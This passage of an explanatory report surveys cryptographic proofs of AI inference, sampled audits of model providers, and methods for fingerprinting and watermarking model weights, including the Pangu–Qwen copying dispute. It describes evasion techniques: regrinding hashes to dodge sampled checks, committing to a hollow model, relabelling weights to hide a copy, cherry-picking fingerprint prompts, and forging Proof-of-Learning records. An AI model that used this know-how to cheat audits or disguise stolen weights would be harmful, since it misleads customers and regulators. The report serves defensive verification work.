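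A provider that honestly serves the ordinary floating-point model will therefore sometimes give an answer it can't prove. The simplest solution is to serve the integer model to everyone. Solberg's software for this generates text as fast as a standard 8-bit version when it handles one request at a time, and 79% as fast when it handles 32 at once.

### Memory, experts and long contexts

A proof has to account for every intermediate value, and these take up far more space than the model. For one 16,384-token sequence, Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers. To reduce memory use, both Sable and FlashProve load and prove one layer at a time, which lets FlashProve run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Memory now limits text length more than model size. Sable ran out of GPU memory on a 32,000-token sequence.

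Attention also makes long texts slower to prove. It compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the length. Sable needs 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens but 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384, the same total number of tokens. FlashProve's limit is 1,024 tokens, and attention is only a small part of the work at that length. FlashProve's figure of 0.56 picoseconds would therefore be too low for a long document or a coding agent's history, and the estimate of 56 GPU-seconds applies only to short texts.

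Mixture-of-experts models should take little work to prove, because the prover can skip the experts that a token doesn't use. FlashProve achieves this saving, but Sable needs about nine times as much work per active parameter on Qwen3-30B-A3B as on Qwen2.5-32B at 4,096 tokens. This is partly because the prover must still handle the commitment to all 30 billion weights, and skipping experts doesn't reduce the work of proving attention. FlashProve's result on a much larger model suggests that better engineering can remove most of this extra work.

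### Proving only a sample

A provider can avoid most of the extra computation by proving only its answers to a few randomly chosen requests. If answering a request with a proof takes 94 times the normal computation, proving one in 1,000 raises the provider's total computation by about 9%, and proving one in 10,000 raises it by less than 1%.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) bases an audit on this idea. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proofs only after the answers arrive. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a proof exposes every false answer, 29 audits are enough to catch it with 95% probability. In the paper's own example, a check exposes only 1% of false answers, so the auditor needs about 3,000 audits, which is still very few for a service with billions of requests a day.

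Their system also lets the provider keep its usual floating-point software. The provider commits to the scores it used to choose each token and, if an answer is audited, proves how far those scores are from those of a full-precision reference model. A substituted model produces much larger differences than rounding does. In their tests, the system slowed the service by about 1%. The guarantee applies to the service as a whole, not to any particular unaudited answer. It also assumes that the provider wants to save money, cheats on at least a tenth of requests and can't recognise the auditor. A provider that served a worse model to one customer in 10,000 would probably escape detection.

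Lim and Yong instead sample parts of a single computation. The prover divides the forward pass into chunks, commits to the values at every boundary, and only then learns which chunks to prove. On Llama-2-70B, it proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds on CPUs. Two were the chunks that touch the prompt and the answer, and the other three were chosen at random from the remaining 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, an audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of catching it. It would take 160 independent audits of the same fault to raise that chance to 95%.

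Making such a sample non-interactive is risky. If a hash of the prover's commitments selects the chunks, a dishonest prover can alter a commitment slightly and hash again until the sample misses the false chunk. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The choice of chunks must therefore depend on something the prover can't control, such as a random number that the auditor sends after the prover has registered its commitments.

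*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), also samples a computation, but one that the provider ran in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The provider commits to its real weights, number formats and hidden prompts, then proves that randomly chosen blocks of the calculation are correct to within a stated rounding error. The design keeps the weights, system prompt and hidden reasoning secret, although Song has not yet completed the proof of zero knowledge for the fastest version.

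At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect nearly the whole computation and so exceed this limit. Reducing the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6. The largest run timed in full used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and a less demanding setting with 153 samples, and it took 450 seconds of GPU time.

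*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces the full arithmetic proof with random checks. The prover commits to a record of the run and reveals only the values along a few random paths from the output back to the input. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. The method's security depends on the assumption that models that behave differently also have clearly different internal values. The proof also reveals some of the weights.

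### Proofs of test scores and training

The same methods can prove a property of the model, such as its score on a test. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on every question and proves each answer, so that anyone can check the total. A customer can later challenge the provider to prove that an answer they received came from the same committed weights. Together, the two proofs serve the same purpose as the two certificates in an enclave-based audit, but don't require trusted hardware.

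At FlashProve's speed, proving a benchmark score is practical for short questions. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and each needs only one checked token, the letter of the answer. If every prompt fits within 1,024 tokens, one H100 could process them in 586 batches of up to 24, at 223 seconds per batch, or about 36 hours in total. A test in which the model reasons at length would take far longer. The proof also wouldn't show whether the developer had trained the model on the questions, or had tried 50 versions and published the best.

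Claims about training are harder to prove, because the proof would have to cover every update to the weights. Xia and colleagues report that, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights takes two to four minutes. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training a large model from scratch takes a great many steps, each requiring far more computation.

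zkLLMPoT, a 2026 system, avoids this by proving something narrower. An auditor chooses some inputs, and the developer proves that the finished model reaches a claimed value of the training objective on them. The cost doesn't depend on how long training lasted. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the computation that the system covers took 131 seconds to prove for 512 tokens, and verification took less than half a second. Although its designers call this a proof of training, it shows how well the model performs on those inputs, and it can't show which data the developer used or left out.

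Some claims about how a model was trained can be proved on a small scale. One system proves that each training step limited the influence of individual examples and added the promised random noise. Together, these measures protect the privacy of people in the data. The system has worked on models with up to 11 million parameters.

### Committed weights and known models

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that a verifier accepts a proof when some set of weights matches the commitment and makes the declared architecture produce the answer from the prompt. This condition does not require the weights to be good, so a company could commit to a poor model, give it an impressive name and still prove that the model produced every answer.

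Customers can recompute Sable's commitment from public weights, as they can with a hash. For a closed model, they still depend on an auditor who has examined the committed weights.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* also finds that a valid proof does not show how much computation the provider did. This is a problem for one of the uses that Anthropic proposes, according to Razzaq. Under rules on the pace of AI development, regulators would confirm that a company's hardware is serving customers.

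Each system also leaves parts of the service unchecked. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice among likely tokens or detect when the provider cuts a reply short, but Sable does both. The software may also contain mistakes. FlashProve's team proved its protocol sound in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

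A proof also doesn't show where the weights came from. A company that stole a competitor's model, or lightly retrained an open one and sold it as its own, could commit to those weights and produce a valid proof for every answer.

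## Showing whose weights a model carries

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI alleged that the Chinese company Huawei had passed off another company's weights as its own. Huawei had just released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that the model came from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They thought Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller model, that is, used its weights to build the experts of a larger model and then trained that model further.

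Both sets of weights were public, so anyone could compare them. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gave four sequences per model, with one number per layer. They measured how closely the two models' sequences rose and fell together. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

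Huawei denied the allegation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the company said it had trained Pangu independently and had not started from anyone else's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei said it had used other open-source code, but a company can do that without using anyone's weights.

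The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to one. Qwen models of different sizes, which Alibaba trained separately, scored as high as 0.9 in HonestAGI's own comparison. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that the correlation was high for models that shared a base, but didn't reliably distinguish independently trained models from models in the same series. A high score might therefore come from a similar design and training recipe.

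Zhang (2025) made a much more detailed comparison in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*. Both models represent each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that the two vocabularies share and calculated the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. For unrelated models, this rotation mixes all the dimensions together, but if one model came from the other, each dimension should still correspond to a single dimension in the other model, though perhaps in a different order.

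Zhang scores the best one-to-one match with a number c, which is 5,120 if the match is perfect. The probability that unrelated models would reach a given score is at most about

p = n! · exp(−c²/2)

where n is the number of dimensions and n! counts the orders they could be in. By this formula, unrelated models should almost never score above 280. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 3,862, which makes p less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Zhang warns that rounding errors make such extreme values unreliable, and that the true probability is much larger. But even if an error had doubled the score, p would still be below 10⁻⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

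Similar training data doesn't seem to explain such a match. Zhang trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models that shared starting weights matched even after training on different data, but models that shared only the data did not. The test can't show which model's weights were copied, so Zhang relied on the release dates. Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B, and Zhang concluded that it reuses Qwen's weights. Huawei's reported statement doesn't explain such a close match.

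### Features that survive relabelling

Someone who copies a model can change its weights without changing what it does. Attention multiplies query weights by key weights, so doubling one set and halving the other leaves the result the same (6×2 and 12×1 are both 12). They can also relabel the dimensions, which puts the same numbers in a different order. A direct comparison of the two files would then find little in common.

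Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, describe a fingerprint made of quantities that these changes don't affect. For each of the first eight layers, the program multiplies the query and key matrices together, which cancels any doubling and halving. It then calculates the singular values of the product, which measure how much a matrix stretches space in different directions. Reordering doesn't change them. For example, [[3, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 2], [3, 0]] both stretch space by 3 and by 2. The program also multiplies the two matrices in the opposite order and calculates the eigenvalues of that product, which neither kind of change affects. It keeps the 256 largest values of each type per layer, scales them, and adds up the differences between two models. A total below 24 counts as a match.

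Quantizing Llama2-7B to 4 bits moved its fingerprint by only 0.016. Llemma, made by training a descendant of Llama 2 on mathematical text, was 12.7 away, and the furthest fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was 21.0 from its base. The nearest unrelated model was 34.5 away. When the researchers deliberately trained Llama2-7B to change its fingerprint, the distance stayed below 17 even after the model's performance had collapsed.

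The margin is smaller for models that have lost many of their weights. A version of Llama2-7B pruned to 1.3 billion parameters was 23.3 away, just inside the limit. The researchers set that limit partly from the gap in their results, and they used only ten unrelated models, so the false-alarm rate across the thousands of public models is unknown. False alarms are a problem for some other methods. REEF, which compares the values inside two models as they process the same text, gave similarities above 0.8 in some layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are unrelated. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* suggests that models trained on trillions of tokens may represent text in similar ways.

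A weight fingerprint also can't show that a model learned from another model's answers. SELF measures a distance of only 3.4 between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because DeepSeek started from the Qwen weights. DeepSeek then trained those weights on text written by its own R1 model, but the fingerprint contains no recognisable trace of R1. A company that trained fresh weights on a competitor's answers would therefore pass a fingerprint check.

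The examiner needs the weights of both models, and a company accused of theft may refuse to hand over its own. SELF assumes that a trusted examiner gets temporary access. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that if accusers could demand weights, some would make false accusations to steal them.

### Replies to secret prompts

An owner can make a model recognisable through an API by training it, before release, to give set replies to secret prompts. The owner can later send those prompts to any service that might be running a copy. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues put the secret inside text that resembles an ordinary instruction and taught it to the model using a small set of added weights.

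Suppose the owner has ten secret prompts, and an unrelated model would give each set reply with probability 0.01. The chance of at least five matches is

P = Σₖ₌₅¹⁰ C(10, k) · 0.01ᵏ · 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

or about 2.4 in 100 million. An owner who tested a million unrelated models would expect only 0.024 false matches.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, so a match on one doesn't make a match on another more likely. If all ten prompts instead test the same unusual skill, and a model gives either every reply or none, the chance of a false match is 1 in 100, roughly 400,000 times higher. Evidence of this kind was central to a dispute over a model called Llama3-V. Zhang recounts that the prompts were rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and the replies were the corresponding modern characters, which an earlier model, MiniCPM, had learned.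 Llama3-V could read the inscriptions too. This was persuasive because few developers would have had that training data, but a hundred correct readings would not count as a hundred independent matches, since they all test the same skill.

The company that runs a stolen copy of a model also controls the server and may not cooperate. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) found that a hostile host could defeat ten published fingerprinting schemes.

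iSeal is an attempt to withstand such a host. A registration authority picks a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. The key sets the weights of a small separate network that scrambles text. The owner then trains the model to turn scrambled sentences back into the originals, with extra symbols that allow for the correction of errors. In a dispute, a judge scrambles a sentence, sends it to the suspect API and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. An exact match isn't necessary, so the host can't escape simply by altering a few words. The judge uses a new sentence each time, and learning one prompt and its reply should not help a host to remove the rest.

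Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal identified all 12 models they tested under more than ten kinds of attack, while older schemes identified none under some of them. Scrambling with the wrong key never triggered the fingerprint. However, the attacks were the designers' own, and their main fine-tuning test used only 52,000 examples, a test that instructional fingerprinting also survived every time. The evidence for SELF's durability is much stronger, because some of its test models had gone through hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

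Implanting a fingerprint can make a model worse. The table shows scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from Xiong and colleagues' comparison.

| Model | No fingerprint | Instructional fingerprinting | iSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 60% | 49% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 49% | 55% |
| Amber-7B | 54% | 50% | 53% |

They call iSeal's effect minimal, which is fair for two of these models but not for Mistral-7B, which lost nine points.

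*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a generator that produces the weight changes for a fingerprint from a text description, with a 99% success rate on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) returns to natural features of the weights. This method needs no prompts or replies, so a host gains nothing by tampering with them, but the examiner must again have the weights. The paper leaves adversarial fine-tuning and model merging for further study. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them, complicates any fingerprint. Averaging a marked model equally with an unmarked copy halves the change that carries the secret, and a merged model may have several legitimate ancestors.

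### A watermark in the weights

An owner can also write a message into the weights themselves. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues set out the basic method in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which concerned image classifiers. The secret key is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. To read a bit, the owner multiplies selected weights by the numbers in that bit's row and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative.

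Suppose four weights are 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the row for one bit is +1, +1, +1, −1. The total is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the bit is 1. If the owner wants a 0, a penalty during training pushes the total below zero. Changing the weights to 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gives −0.2. A real layer has so many weights that each one needs to change only slightly, and the ordinary training objective keeps the model accurate.

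If each bit read from an unrelated model is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a 64-bit message appears by chance in about one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such models. Quantization changes each weight a little, and many of these changes cancel out in the total. Uchida and colleagues found that the message survived fine-tuning and remained complete after they removed 65% of the parameters. Relabelling is a bigger problem, because the key applies to the weights in a particular order. An owner who still has the original model could use a method like Zhang's to work out the new order, then restore the original order before reading the message.

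### False claims and registration

The same arithmetic lets a dishonest person claim someone else's model. When a model has more weights than the message has bits, it's easy to compute a key that extracts "property of Alice" from almost any set of weights. Secret prompts have a similar weakness. If an unrelated model gives a predetermined reply with probability 0.01, someone who tries 1,000 prompts can expect about ten matches, and could present only those ten as a perfect score. Some natural fingerprints are vulnerable too. Zhang and colleagues show that an accuser using HuRef, an earlier method that can compare models on chosen inputs, can select inputs that make unrelated models look alike.

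Registration before release prevents anyone from choosing the evidence to fit the suspect model. The owner publishes a hash of the key, prompts, expected replies and rule for declaring a match, and reveals the contents only in a dispute. iSeal goes further by having the authority choose the key and test sentences, so the owner can't pick sentences that ordinary models would happen to reproduce. But its judge and authority must be honest and keep the key secret.

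The registration date is also evidence of who came first, which a comparison of weights doesn't provide. A thief can add a second fingerprint to a stolen copy and register that, but the registration will be later, and the owner's original won't contain the thief's fingerprint. This doesn't help with models that were public before anyone registered a fingerprint for them.

### A record of the training

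A developer accused of copying might instead show how it made the model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to do this. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, along with the training settings and the order of the data. A verifier picks some of the saved weights, repeats the training steps that followed, and checks that the results roughly match the next saved weights. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof of training, this requires no cryptographic proof of the calculations, but the verifier must see the data and weights.

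Someone who copied only the finished weights wouldn't have this history. A model's random starting weights may also be useful evidence, since *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that traces of them remain detectable at every stage of training. A developer that had kept its starting weights could show that they match the finished model.

Training records can be forged, however, because the verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences, as it does when rerunning an answer. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who include several of the original designers, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forging a record for a stolen model can take much less computation than training the model. They concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how training works. Publishing hashes of the saved weights during training would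 at least stop anyone from backdating a record. A company accused of copying another model could then produce early weights that match its own finished model and predate the other model's release.
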